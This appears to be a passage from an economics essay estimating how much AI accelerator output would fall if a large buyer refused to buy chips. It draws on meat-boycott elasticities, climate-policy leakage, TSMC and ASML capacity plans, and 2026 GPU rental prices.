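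For factories that nobody has built yet, market power instead reduces the effect of a withdrawal. Suppose the industry can build as much capacity as it likes at the same cost per accelerator, and a buyer of ten accelerators withdraws. Competing manufacturers would build capacity for ten fewer. A single seller facing the same straight-line demand would build for only five fewer, because its most profitable output is half what competitors would make. It would lower its price, and other buyers would take the other five. If a designer and a foundry each had this kind of power and each added its own margin, output would fall by 2.5.

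Nvidia and TSMC are hard to match to any of these cases because neither behaves like the single seller in the table. A seller maximizing this year's profit would raise its price until the queue disappeared, but both companies have left customers waiting while trying to expand. They may be protecting relationships or market share, and a seller with those aims might respond to a refusal by serving customers it had been turning away.

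Economists have studied a comparable problem with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. In *Unilateral Climate Policy*, Bohringer simulates what happens when the European Union puts a price on carbon and so burns less oil. If oil producers compete, higher emissions elsewhere offset a little under 20% of the reduction. If OPEC sets its output to maximize profit, the offset falls below 10%, because OPEC may cut supply so far that the oil price rises and other countries burn less too.

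Bohringer also considers simpler rules that OPEC might follow, which would have different effects if an accelerator seller followed them. If the seller fixes its output, one buyer's refusal doesn't change the total. If it fixes its price instead, output falls by one accelerator for each one refused, provided there is no queue. A seller that needs a certain revenue might even make more accelerators after losing a customer, if it could recover the lost revenue by selling more at a lower price.

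The oil result probably overstates how much chip sellers would cut output. OPEC can sell the oil it leaves in the ground later, but a chipmaker can't recover the production it loses while a plant is idle. A chip seller may also be able to give a new customer a discount without giving it to everyone, which would remove the main reason to hold output down.

### What boycotts of meat show

People have long used the same calculation in arguments about eating meat, where the usual objection is that someone else will eat whatever a vegetarian leaves. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* derives the result from supply and demand curves. It uses the term "cumulative elasticity factor" for the output effect. *The Effects of Diet Choices*, also from Animal Charity Evaluators, gives the example of a person who gives up ten hot dogs a year. If producers then make six fewer,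 the factor is 0.6.

One shopper is a tiny part of the market, so s is almost one and the formula becomes e / (e + d). Animal Charity Evaluators applied it to estimates of how news coverage of animal welfare had affected demand. For pork, with a supply elasticity of 0.99 and a demand elasticity of 0.636, a 2.65% fall in demand became a 1.61% fall in output. For poultry, with a supply elasticity of 0.22 and a demand elasticity of 0.43, a 5.01% fall in demand became a 1.7% fall in output.

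The best-known figures come from the book that Tomasik reviewed, and the published version may differ from the draft he saw. They give the fall in total consumption when one person gives up one unit:

| Product given up | Fall in total consumption |
|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 lb |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 lb |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 lb |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 lb |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 lb |
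| One egg | 0.91 egg |

On these numbers, most of what a vegetarian gives up is never produced, but the numbers are far too uncertain to justify two decimal places. *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism* (Lusk and Norwood 2009) uses different elasticities, based on another economist's estimates for the American livestock market. Its long-run supply elasticities are 0.817 for cattle, 1.555 for hogs and 0.695 for chickens. Combining these with the demand side of the same model, and ignoring changes in the price of feed, gives an output effect of about 0.32 for beef, 0.50 for pork and 0.08 for chicken.

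Chicken is near the top of one list and at the bottom of the other, although Norwood worked on both. Much of the gap comes from demand, because buyers in the 2009 model take much more chicken when the price falls slightly. Animal Charity Evaluators uses a range of 0.06 to 0.7 for chicken, which covers nearly the whole gap between the two estimates. The poultry elasticities the group found in US government sources varied even more, and combining the extremes gives output effects from 0.05 to 0.98.

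Economists have decades of price and quantity data on meat, yet they still can't say precisely how much chicken production falls when one buyer withdraws. Any estimate for AI accelerators should be less certain, because that market is only a few years old and shortages have distorted it for much of that time.

*How much does consumption affect production?*, an online essay, argues that such estimates shouldn't use short-run elasticities at all, because over the long term production should fall roughly one for one with consumption, even for small individual decisions. In the formula, this corresponds to an extremely large e, which describes an industry that can grow or shrink without any change in its cost per unit. This is a reason to expect that refusing to buy chips would reduce output more in later years than this year. The argument is weaker if shortages of machines, engineers or sites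 make each additional factory cost more than the last.

Lusk and Norwood also account for falling input prices, which the simple formula leaves out. When Americans eat 1% less meat, farmers need less feed, and the price of corn falls by 1.72%, which makes animals cheaper to raise. With lower demand for meat and cheaper corn combined, beef costs 1.81% less, pork 1.43% less and chicken 2.29% less, so people who still eat meat have a reason to eat more. Accelerators also share inputs. A company that refuses Nvidia's GPUs may leave more high-bandwidth memory for the makers of rival chips, so counting only Nvidia's sales would exaggerate the fall in total output.

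### What climate policy shows

When one group of countries burns less oil, gas and coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Climate economists call this leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions outside the group divided by the cut inside it. Leakage is therefore the counterpart of displacement.

Harstad (2012) reports in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* that most estimates of leakage are between 5% and 25%. That would correspond to an output effect of 0.75 to 0.95, far higher than in the chip examples with inflexible supply. If lower fuel prices were the only cause of leakage, 25% leakage would mean that the world's fuel producers respond to price three times as strongly as consumers outside the group. Chip factories that are already full cannot respond that strongly within a year.

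Leakage is higher when the group is small, as the formula would predict. One study that Harstad cites estimated leakage from the Kyoto Protocol at 22% with the United States and 28% without it. He also says that leakage can be higher over a long period. In a long-run model where companies could open and close, it was up to 130%, meaning that the policy increased total emissions. This suggests that refusing to buy chips would not necessarily become more effective over time.

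At the opposite extreme, supply does not respond at all. Sinn (2023) argues that a cut in oil demand by green countries reduces consumption only if producers extract less, because somebody will burn whatever fuel is extracted. This is almost exactly the claim about AI chips, with e equal to zero. But Sinn's claim is conditional, and whether producers cut output has to be tested separately for each market.

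Harstad suspects that a boycott of tropical timber would fail because a lower price would lead other buyers to take more. He recommends that countries worried about climate change buy coal deposits abroad and leave them unused. They would buy those that cost the most to mine, which the owners would sell cheaply because they could earn little from them.

The equivalent for chips would be to buy accelerators and never switch them on. In the example with e at 0.2 and d at 1, a company that refuses ten accelerators leaves about 98 for others to use, while a company that buys ten and keeps them in a warehouse leaves 90. But the second company would have to pay full price for new accelerators every year, because a chip factory keeps producing, unlike a closed coal mine. Its orders would also give suppliers a reason to expand.

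Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, shows that cuts in supply also leak. If one country stops drilling, the price of oil rises and others drill more. Equal cuts in demand and supply, made together, leave the price unchanged, so there is no leakage. If someone removed capacity for ten accelerators just as a buyer refused ten, the price for other buyers wouldn't fall, and output would drop by the full ten. A company that only buys chips can't remove that capacity by itself.

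### Where chips differ

Bohringer distinguishes two causes of leakage, the fall in fuel prices and foreign competition. For example, if a carbon price makes European steel more expensive, foreign steelmakers win its customers and burn more fuel. Studies usually find that the fall in fuel prices causes more leakage than competition does.

The formula for the output effect covers only the first cause, because it assumes that the refusing buyer's departure does not change how many accelerators the others want at a given price. That assumption is doubtful for AI companies. Axios notes that a laboratory that buys too little computing power loses customers to its competitors. Those competitors then need more accelerators, even at the same price, whereas a person who gives up meat does not make their neighbours want more of it. If new orders from rivals replaced half of a refused order in this way,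 an output effect of 0.18 would become 0.09. On the other hand, rivals may have been buying partly to keep up with the refuser, in which case they might buy less once it left.

Meat also has many more producers. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, argue that individual shoppers affect how many animals farmers raise, in part because farming is highly competitive. When demand falls, a farmer with thin margins cannot accept a lower price and keep producing as much. Nvidia and the memory companies have had room to accept a lower price and keep selling, so that part of the argument does not apply to them.

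The other part of their argument is that supply chains pass on information about demand, and the chip supply chain may do this better than the chicken supply chain. A chicken farmer never learns that a particular shopper has become a vegetarian, and finds out about falling demand through lower prices or smaller orders. TSMC would hear directly from a large cloud company that stopped buying, and could plan a smaller factory before chip prices changed.

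## How far does chip supply respond when orders fall?

TSMC would soon know that a large customer had left. Whether it then made fewer chips would depend on how much of its output it could still change. Economists distinguish the short-run elasticity of supply, which covers only changes in output from existing plants, from the long-run elasticity, which also covers plants that companies have time to build or cancel.

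| Way supply can change | Time it takes | Possible result of a fall in orders |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing lines harder or less hard | Weeks to a few months | Idle machines, but only once the queue has gone |
| Switching lines to other products | A few months to a year | Fewer accelerators, and more phone chips, CPUs or ordinary memory |
| Building and equipping new plants | Two to three years | Smaller plants, or later ones |

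The two to three years is C.C. Wei's figure for a new plant. The shorter times are rough estimates.

### Running the same lines harder or less hard

TSMC's forecasts for 2026 suggest how much more it can get from its existing plants. In January, on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei expected revenue to grow by close to 30% that year. By October he expected 44%, according to Focus Taiwan. Nine months is too short to build a plant, so the extra revenue came from plants that were already running or about to open.

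The new forecast is about 11% higher than the old one. Part of the increase may come from higher prices or a more expensive mix of chips, so output probably grew by less than 11%. TSMC's estimate of the machines it needed to meet demand nearly doubled. If that surge in demand added a tenth or less to the year's output, the short-run elasticity of supply is very low.

While there is a queue, output is even less likely to fall. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, cited high utilisation as one of the main reasons for its profits, so the company would offer a cancelled slot to the next customer. At most, it might use the gap to catch up on maintenance.

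In July an analyst told TSMC that investors assumed demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30–50% above supply, and asked whether the gap was larger. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, would not give a number but called it "a very big gap". If demand is 30% above supply, customers would have to withdraw orders equal to 30% of TSMC's capacity on these processes before any machine stood idle. If customers have ordered more than they need, the real gap is smaller, though probably still larger than any one AI company's purchases.

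If the queue did disappear, TSMC might leave machines idle before it cut prices. It calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and Wei said he would not raise prices four- or fivefold in a shortage because his customers could not survive it. A company that holds prices steady in a boom may do the same in a slump. Memory makers have responded to past slumps by cutting production.

### Switching to other products

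A manufacturer that switches capacity from AI accelerators to other chips can produce fewer accelerators while processing the same number of wafers. Switching is therefore the most likely way for a refusal to reduce accelerator output within about a year, provided that a customer outside AI wants the capacity more than the next AI company in the queue.

Few companies could take up spare 3-nanometre wafers at short notice. Wei said in January that a customer needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully, and another one to two years to bring an approved product to volume production. Only a company with a finished 3-nanometre design, such as Apple, could use the wafers within months.

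These companies may not want many more wafers. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer products. TSMC's revenue by type of product also suggests that phone makers have kept most of their supply. Phone chips brought in about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. They brought in about $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue shares in Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Over the same period, revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and CPUs, rose from about $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion. Phone sales are seasonal and these figures cover every process generation, so they are only a rough guide. But if phone makers already get most of the wafers they want, whatever one AI company gives up will probably go to another.

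Memory makers have a better alternative, because they can make ordinary memory instead of HBM. HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, so the wafers used for the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Nvidia B300 could supply more than 50 PCs with 16 gigabytes each. Ordinary memory is also expensive now. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was about 68%.

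A memory maker that lost an HBM customer would compare what a wafer earns as HBM with what it earns as PC memory. It would have no reason to switch as long as other AI companies were waiting for HBM and would pay more per wafer than PC makers. If the two uses earned about the same, losing even one large customer could move some production out of AI. Switching would probably take some months, because the maker would have to finish the HBM wafers it had already started. It would also leave the equipment that stacks the dies mostly unused.

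### TSMC's investment as a test

How far supply responds in the long run depends on new plants. TSMC's yearly spending on buildings and machines, or capital expenditure, shows how closely its plans have followed demand.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 (average) | $33 billion | |
| 2023 | $30 billion | |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | –2% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% |
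| 2026, planned in January | $52–56 billion | +32% |
| 2026, planned since July | $60–64 billion | +52% |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from subtracting the figures for later years from the multi-year totals that TSMC gave in January. The changes for 2026 are calculated from the midpoint of each range. TSMC did not change the July plan in October.

TSMC's spending began to rise in 2025, about two years after its customers' spending did. TSMC has reacted much faster since then. In April it said 2026 spending would be near the top of the range it gave in January, and in July it raised the range. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that analysts expect spending to rise further in 2027, to about $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

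Wei said planned spending rose in July mainly because demand kept growing and customers were pressing for more capacity. He also cited more expensive machines, which meant that planned capacity rose by less than planned spending. The capacity to make one 2-nanometre wafer a month also costs substantially more to build than the same capacity for 3-nanometre wafers.

At the end of 2025, TSMC estimated how many machines it would have to buy to meet customers' demand in 2026. UDN's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026) quotes Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, as saying that the estimate had risen to 1.5 times that number one quarter later and 1.9 times by July. TSMC now has nearly 20 plants under way around the world, up from four or five at a time in the past.

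TSMC's equipment needs rose by 90% while the midpoint of its budget rose by only 15%, a gap that Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026) also reports. Differences in machine prices may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that TSMC can't get all the machines it wants this year. It spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and only $13.8 billion in the third. To reach even the bottom of its budget range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth, far more than in any other quarter of the year.

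The record therefore supports the view that demand drives capacity, after a delay that has ranged from a few months to two years. There is much less evidence about what happens when demand falls. The small cuts of 2023 and 2024 happened while AI orders were rising, and they followed a burst of investment that Stratechery attributes to pandemic shortages and hopes for 5G.

TSMC has kept the option of slowing its expansion. When it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona in July, bringing the total to $265 billion, it gave no firm schedule. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the timing would mostly depend on the market and on customers' demand. In January, TSMC had said much the same about its second Japanese plant.

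TSMC can also stop partway through a project. It had finished the building for its second Arizona plant by January 2026 and expects production to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). It could have responded to a slump during those 18 months or so by installing fewer machines. TSMC's newest project, an additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, should start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after Wei announced it. TSMC had presumably begun planning earlier, but the short interval suggests that a withdrawal in late 2026 could still affect some of the capacity due in 2028.

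### The limit set by machines

Demand can increase capacity only if someone can build it, and TSMC's executives have disagreed about whether bottlenecks limit expansion. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June Wei described bottlenecks reaching as far as equipment makers and their suppliers. In July Huang told investors that TSMC did not foresee any bottleneck to its expansion plans, because it prepares with toolmakers well in advance. In September Hou said there was a limit to how much money could speed up expansion. According to UDN's *AI需求半年翻近倍 台積電侯永清：建廠速度提升5倍仍追不上*, he pointed to a shortage of construction workers in Taiwan and Arizona, and said equipment makers couldn't double their output at once.

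Huang may have meant only that TSMC can carry out the plans it has published, which already allow for what suppliers can deliver. Hou was comparing those plans with what customers want. If TSMC wants to build more than it can, a modest fall in orders would shorten its list of unmet requests without changing its construction plans.

ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines is the hardest part of this limit to get around. ASML sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that this will not fully meet demand in either year, and that the first phase of ASML's new Eindhoven site will not be ready until 2029.

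Chipmakers queue for machines just as their customers queue for chips, so if TSMC gave up an EUV machine due in 2028, ASML could sell it to Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron or Intel. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter, so the machine might be used to make memory for AI accelerators. When ASML's output limits how much capacity can be built, one chipmaker ordering fewer machines changes where the new capacity is built, and perhaps what it makes, but has little effect on the total.

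The limit can move, however. ASML also sells upgrades that let customers process more wafers on machines they already own, and its third-quarter revenue from servicing and upgrades was about €400 million above its forecast. Customers are asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, and ASML is looking for ways to raise its 2028 capacity by more than 30%. In International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says customers' equipment forecasts depend mainly on "their views on the size and duration of AI-related investments". A large buyer's refusal could change those views, but the effect would reach ASML's own suppliers late, and chip output would fall years after that.

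### How much growth comes from new plants?

The computing power available to leading AI laboratories has been growing about threefold a year. In a rough breakdown of that growth, better chips multiply computing power by 1.4 each year, new plants by 1.2, and AI's growing share of leading-edge wafers by 1.8, for a combined factor of 3.02. Under this breakdown, computing power would still grow about 2.5-fold in a year with no new plants, so if a refusal to buy chips affected only plant construction, the effect would at first be hard to notice.

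ASML's plans fit the figure for new plants fairly well. If the installed base of EUV machines grows by 20% this year and ASML then raises deliveries by 30% a year, the installed base will grow by about 22% next year and 23% the year after. TSMC plans to grow somewhat faster. An analyst on the July call cited a company chart that showed its combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity growing by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and its 2-nanometre capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei replied that the numbers were now bigger. A factor of 1.2 may therefore be slightly low for TSMC, although some of its growth comes from converting older lines.

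AI's share of wafers can't keep growing 1.8-fold each year. If AI already uses 60% of 3-nanometre wafers, its share can grow by at most two-thirds before it uses them all. TSMC's forecasts also imply a slowdown. Multiplying 1.2 by 1.8 gives 2.16-fold annual growth in the number of wafers AI uses, but in January TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by close to the mid-to-high 50s in percentage terms each year between 2024 and 2029. Wei said in July that growth would be stronger than that, but didn't give a figure.

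Once AI can't take any more wafers from phones and PCs, growth slows to about 1.7 times a year (1.4 × 1.2), and new plants account for a larger share of that growth. Cancelling orders for 2029 could therefore matter more than cancelling the same share of orders for 2026, even if suppliers don't respond more strongly.

### A cautious supplier and a buyer who cancels

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, calls TSMC the brake on AI. A foundry must keep paying for plants it can't fill, and Thompson argues that TSMC limits this risk by building too little. The risk then passes to the cloud companies, which lose revenue they could have earned with more chips. He thinks begging TSMC to build more won't help, because that means asking it to take the risk back, and that only competition from Samsung or Intel would change its behaviour. In Thompson and Sharp's *This Week in Stratechery*, he warned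 that shortages at the end of the decade could dramatically curtail AI's impact unless buyers act.

When Thompson wrote this, TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. It has since raised that figure, and Wei said in October that he had no intention of leaving business to others. He also said TSMC had sent a team to Texas to look for another site. Thompson could fairly reply that supply was still far short of demand in July, and that most of the new plants will open in 2028 or later.

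A cancellation can reduce the capacity TSMC plans to add, even if TSMC builds less than customers ask for. Suppose TSMC thinks demand in 2029 could be anywhere from 80 to 180 accelerators, all equally likely, and adds capacity only if there is at least a 70% chance of using it. It builds for 110, although it expects demand of 130 on average. If a customer who would have bought ten in any market then leaves, the range becomes 70 to 170. TSMC now builds for 100, cutting its plans by the full ten even though its caution already made a shortage likely.

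Capacity would stay at 110, however, if that customer would have bought only in a strong market, say when total demand was above 130. TSMC's calculation depends on the chance that demand falls below 110, and the customer was never going to buy in those cases. A cautious supplier therefore responds most to losing customers it expected to keep buying in bad times. Wei said in January that he had checked the cloud companies' finances and found them "very rich". Losing one of them would probably affect his plans more than losing a young laboratory that can pay only if its revenue keeps growing.

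Wei also discounts what customers tell him. He said in July that he believes each of them, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because their chief executives are all aggressive. Some of them are presumably forecasting that they will win the same business, so if one stopped buying AI chips, the others' forecasts would become more believable and TSMC might cut its plans by very little. If a hyperscaler stopped because AI was not earning enough, Wei might start to doubt the others too, but he would have less reason to if it stopped over safety concerns and said so.

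Zavier Wong, a market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), said chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending. He didn't say whether he meant share prices, orders or production. Share prices could fall the same day, but production would hardly change this year as long as other customers were waiting for chips.

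Thompson's argument also implies that refusing to buy chips could have a much larger effect on a rival such as Intel than on TSMC, where a cancelled order is one among many. He quotes Intel's statement that it needs "a meaningful external customer" to earn an acceptable return on its investment. If a large AI company was about to become that customer and then withdrew, Intel might not build the capacity at all.

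### When customers pay for the plant

A customer can take back the risk of adding capacity by paying for it. Several customers have reportedly offered to fund new lines at SK Hynix. If SK Hynix would build a line only with a customer's money, and that customer withdraws before paying, SK Hynix would need another backer. It might find one among the other customers that made offers. Withdrawing after the line is running has little effect, because the line already exists.

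Musk's companies plan to build and operate their own AI chip complex, Terafab, and may sublease part of it to TSMC, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). If they dropped the project, no other company would have an obvious reason to build the same plant.

Long-term contracts have a similar effect with less cash up front. Fouquet said chipmakers were getting more long-term commitments from customers and were speeding up their building plans as a result. If a large buyer refuses to sign such a contract, chipmakers have less evidence of future demand to support those plans. Some chip designers finance the companies that buy their chips, but Wei said TSMC does not finance its customers' customers.

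If ASML has already sold its whole output for 2028, a customer that pays for SK Hynix's machines mainly moves SK Hynix up the queue. The money adds to total capacity only if it leads ASML and its suppliers to expand.

### A 10% cut, year by year

Suppose that in January 2027 a group of companies tells its suppliers that it will not buy any more accelerators, and forecast orders fall by 10% in every year from then on. The numbers are invented, and the example makes four assumptions:

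- Manufacturers finish every plant due to open before 2029.
- For 2029 and later, they plan capacity for 80% of forecast orders, because they distrust the rest.
- If they have to share out scarce accelerators, each customer gets the same proportion of its order.
- Prices stay the same, and no other buyer orders more.

The last column adds a limit on machines, which allows output of at most 132 in 2029 and 155 in 2030.

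| Year | Forecast orders | Output if demand decides expansion | Output if machines also limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 140 → 126 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| 2028 | 160 → 144 | 120 → 120 | 120 → 120 |
| 2029 | 180 → 162 | 144 → 130 | 132 → 130 |
| 2030 | 200 → 180 | 160 → 144 | 155 → 144 |

A 10% cut in orders doesn't affect output for the first two years, because orders still exceed what the factories can make. If manufacturers base expansion on demand, output in 2029 is 10% lower than it would have been. They add capacity for only 10 accelerators that year instead of the planned 24, so the cut in orders removes about 60% of the expansion. Output then grows at almost its old pace and reaches 144 one year late.

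When machines are limited, output falls by only about 2 in 2029, because manufacturers could not have built everything they planned anyway. It falls by 11 in 2030.

The refusing companies would have received a tenth of each year's output. If demand determines expansion, the output effect is therefore zero in 2027 and 2028, and one from 2029 onward. If machines also limit expansion, the effect is zero in 2027 and 2028, about 0.2 in 2029 and 0.7 in 2030. If manufacturers expected waiting customers to replace half of the lost orders, they would cut their plans by half as much. Output in 2029 would then be 137 if demand determines expansion. If machines also limit it, output would stay at 132, the same as if nobody had refused.

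## How strongly do other buyers respond to price?

How much of a lost order waiting customers would replace depends on what an extra accelerator is worth to them. Some would buy one at today's price, while others would buy only if the price fell.

### Why companies want accelerators

Demand for AI chips comes from customers' demand for AI services and from laboratories' budgets for developing better models. In a 2026 blog post, Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing went on inference (running finished models for users). He thinks the share is now about half, if not more.

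A company's response to chip rents depends on its profit margin. Patel guesses that Anthropic's margin was 40% in 2025 and is above 80% this year on its Fable model. At an 80% margin, Anthropic would spend $20 on computing for every $100 of sales. If rents doubled, it would spend $40 and still keep $60, so it would have little reason to rent fewer chips. A company that runs a freely available model for customers at a 10% margin would start losing money if rents rose by about 11%, and would expand quickly if they fell.

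A laboratory with a fixed computing budget has a price elasticity of one, because it buys as much computing as the budget covers. A laboratory trying to match a rival's training runs might raise more money when chips become expensive, which would put its elasticity below one. If cheaper chips make many new experiments worthwhile, a laboratory's elasticity is above one.

In a shortage, laboratories may want more chips even if chip prices don't fall. According to CNAS, laboratories that run short of computing limit customers' usage, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse service. A company that is turning away paying customers could immediately use chips that another company declined to buy.

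Scientists on fixed grants are much more sensitive to price. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* reports that Amazon charged $31.46 an hour for a reserved machine with eight H100s. The price had risen to $47.76 by the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), so a grant that used to pay for 100 hours now pays for 66. But scientists are a tiny part of the market. CNAS compares $30 million of federal funding for academic AI computing with about $690 billion of planned investment by the largest cloud companies.

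### Prices in 2026

GPU rental prices respond to demand sooner than chip prices do because, according to Huang, Nvidia does not raise a price it has quoted. SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, cloud companies had no GPUs left to rent on demand, and customers who already had GPUs were keeping them despite the higher prices.

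Other rental prices fell before they rose. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites data from the company Ornn showing that H100 and B200 rents dropped about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, and that most rents began to recover in April and May. Patel says spot prices, the prices for short rentals without a long contract, reached their low point in February and had risen by more than 40% since then.

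Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which also relies on Ornn's data, reports that between January and late October rents rose 160% for H200s, 120% for B200s and 35% for H100s. The Russian article gives these increases as 143%, 111% and 54%, but its figures probably come from a different calculation. Asianet also reports that rents were 9% to 143% above what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years.

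Rent levels are also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Comparing the rental index in the spring with the advertised price in the autumn would therefore overstate any rise in rents.

Large customers have paid more than the spot price. Patel says Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, roughly twice the spot price. SpaceX's regulatory filing puts the figure at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. That is about $11.50 per GPU per hour. Part of the premium pays for a better product, because laboratories need a secure place for their models and customers' data, and enough machines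 together to use them efficiently. The premium therefore does not show that Google would pay double for the kind of short rental sold at the spot price.

Prices have risen much less at the factories. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites a report by the research firm TrendForce that TSMC may charge up to 20% more for CoWoS packaging. Advanced wafers could cost 5–10% more in 2027. Customers who want more than their allocation might also pay a premium that could raise some costs by as much as 25%. TSMC has not confirmed any of this.

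If the report is right, a refusal could even increase TSMC's revenue. If one customer gave up wafers at the ordinary price, TSMC could sell them at the premium to another customer already over its allocation. TSMC would lose revenue only if it ran out of customers willing to pay at least the ordinary price.

### After the October fall in AI shares

AI-linked shares fell sharply in October. Nvidia's shares were down 7.6% for the month by the 23rd, and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius were among those that fell the most. Investors doubted that heavily indebted data-centre operators would earn enough to justify their spending.

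GPU rents mostly did not fall with share prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports hourly rents of $9.52 for B200s and $10.85 for B300s on 28 November, and says H100 and H200 rents also rose that week.

There was one sign of weaker demand. In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its price for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to $10–12, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). SemiAnalysis also said that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was already offering them to other customers for about $5 an hour. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* reports that the $5 price was about 23% below the H200 rental rate that week.

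ITHome's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives had told analysts its lease with SpaceX would not extend beyond the second quarter of 2027. But Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted another 10 gigawatts.

SpaceX's 23% discount is weak evidence about how far rents would fall if a large tenant left today. It might mean that SpaceX couldn't place 50,000 chips at the current price, but $5 is an asking price for delivery in 2027, when H200s will be older and customers will have newer chips to choose from.

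The Blackwell price cut is also less significant than it looks. The analysis firm New Street Research thinks SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices closer to those that Anthropic and Google already paid. Google's rate of about $11.50 falls within the new range, which fits this explanation. The figures also suggest that the large premium Patel described had mostly disappeared by late November, although the two spot prices may come from different sources.

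### Why rising rents do not reveal the elasticity

In 2026 companies used more accelerators even though many of them cost more to rent. AI had become more useful, so companies wanted more chips at any given price.

Suppose customers rent 100 accelerators at $2 an hour one year and 200 at $3 the next. The table shows how many they would have wanted to rent in the second year if the price had stayed at $2.

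| Assumed elasticity of demand | Wanted at $2 in the second year | Growth in demand at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 245 | 2.4-fold |
| 1 | 300 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 450 | 4.5-fold |

All three rows fit the same prices and quantities, so those figures alone cannot show which elasticity is right. Economists call this the identification problem. To solve it, they look for a change in supply that is unrelated to demand and watch how the price responds.

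Demand has shifted a great deal. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the shortage to AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours after a single request. A software engineer running several agents can easily use more computing in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

The arrival of Nvidia's B200 comes closer to a change in supply. The investor Tunguz notes that B200s cost more to rent than H200s when they reached the market in September 2025, but that the difference had shrunk to $0.28 an hour by November as supply grew rapidly. It widened to $1.80 after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The initial narrowing suggests that customers did not immediately absorb all the new chips at the original premium. But customers could switch between the two chips, so the change in their relative price is weak evidence about demand for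 accelerators as a whole.

### What economists have measured

The best estimates are for tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open-source model there at different prices. The data include 32,539 observations of how many tokens each company processed each day.

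The simplest comparison gives an elasticity of 0.55, but it understates how much customers respond to price because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing only companies that run the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also controls for lasting differences between the companies and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

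This method handles shifts in demand well, because a surge of interest in a model affects every company that runs it. But it mostly measures customers switching between companies, which doesn't increase the total number of tokens. OpenRouter's software also chooses the company for some customers, partly based on price. Demirer and colleagues think the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller in the short run. It may be higher over several years, as firms find new uses for AI. The abstract of the 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis no longer lists the elasticity among its main findings.

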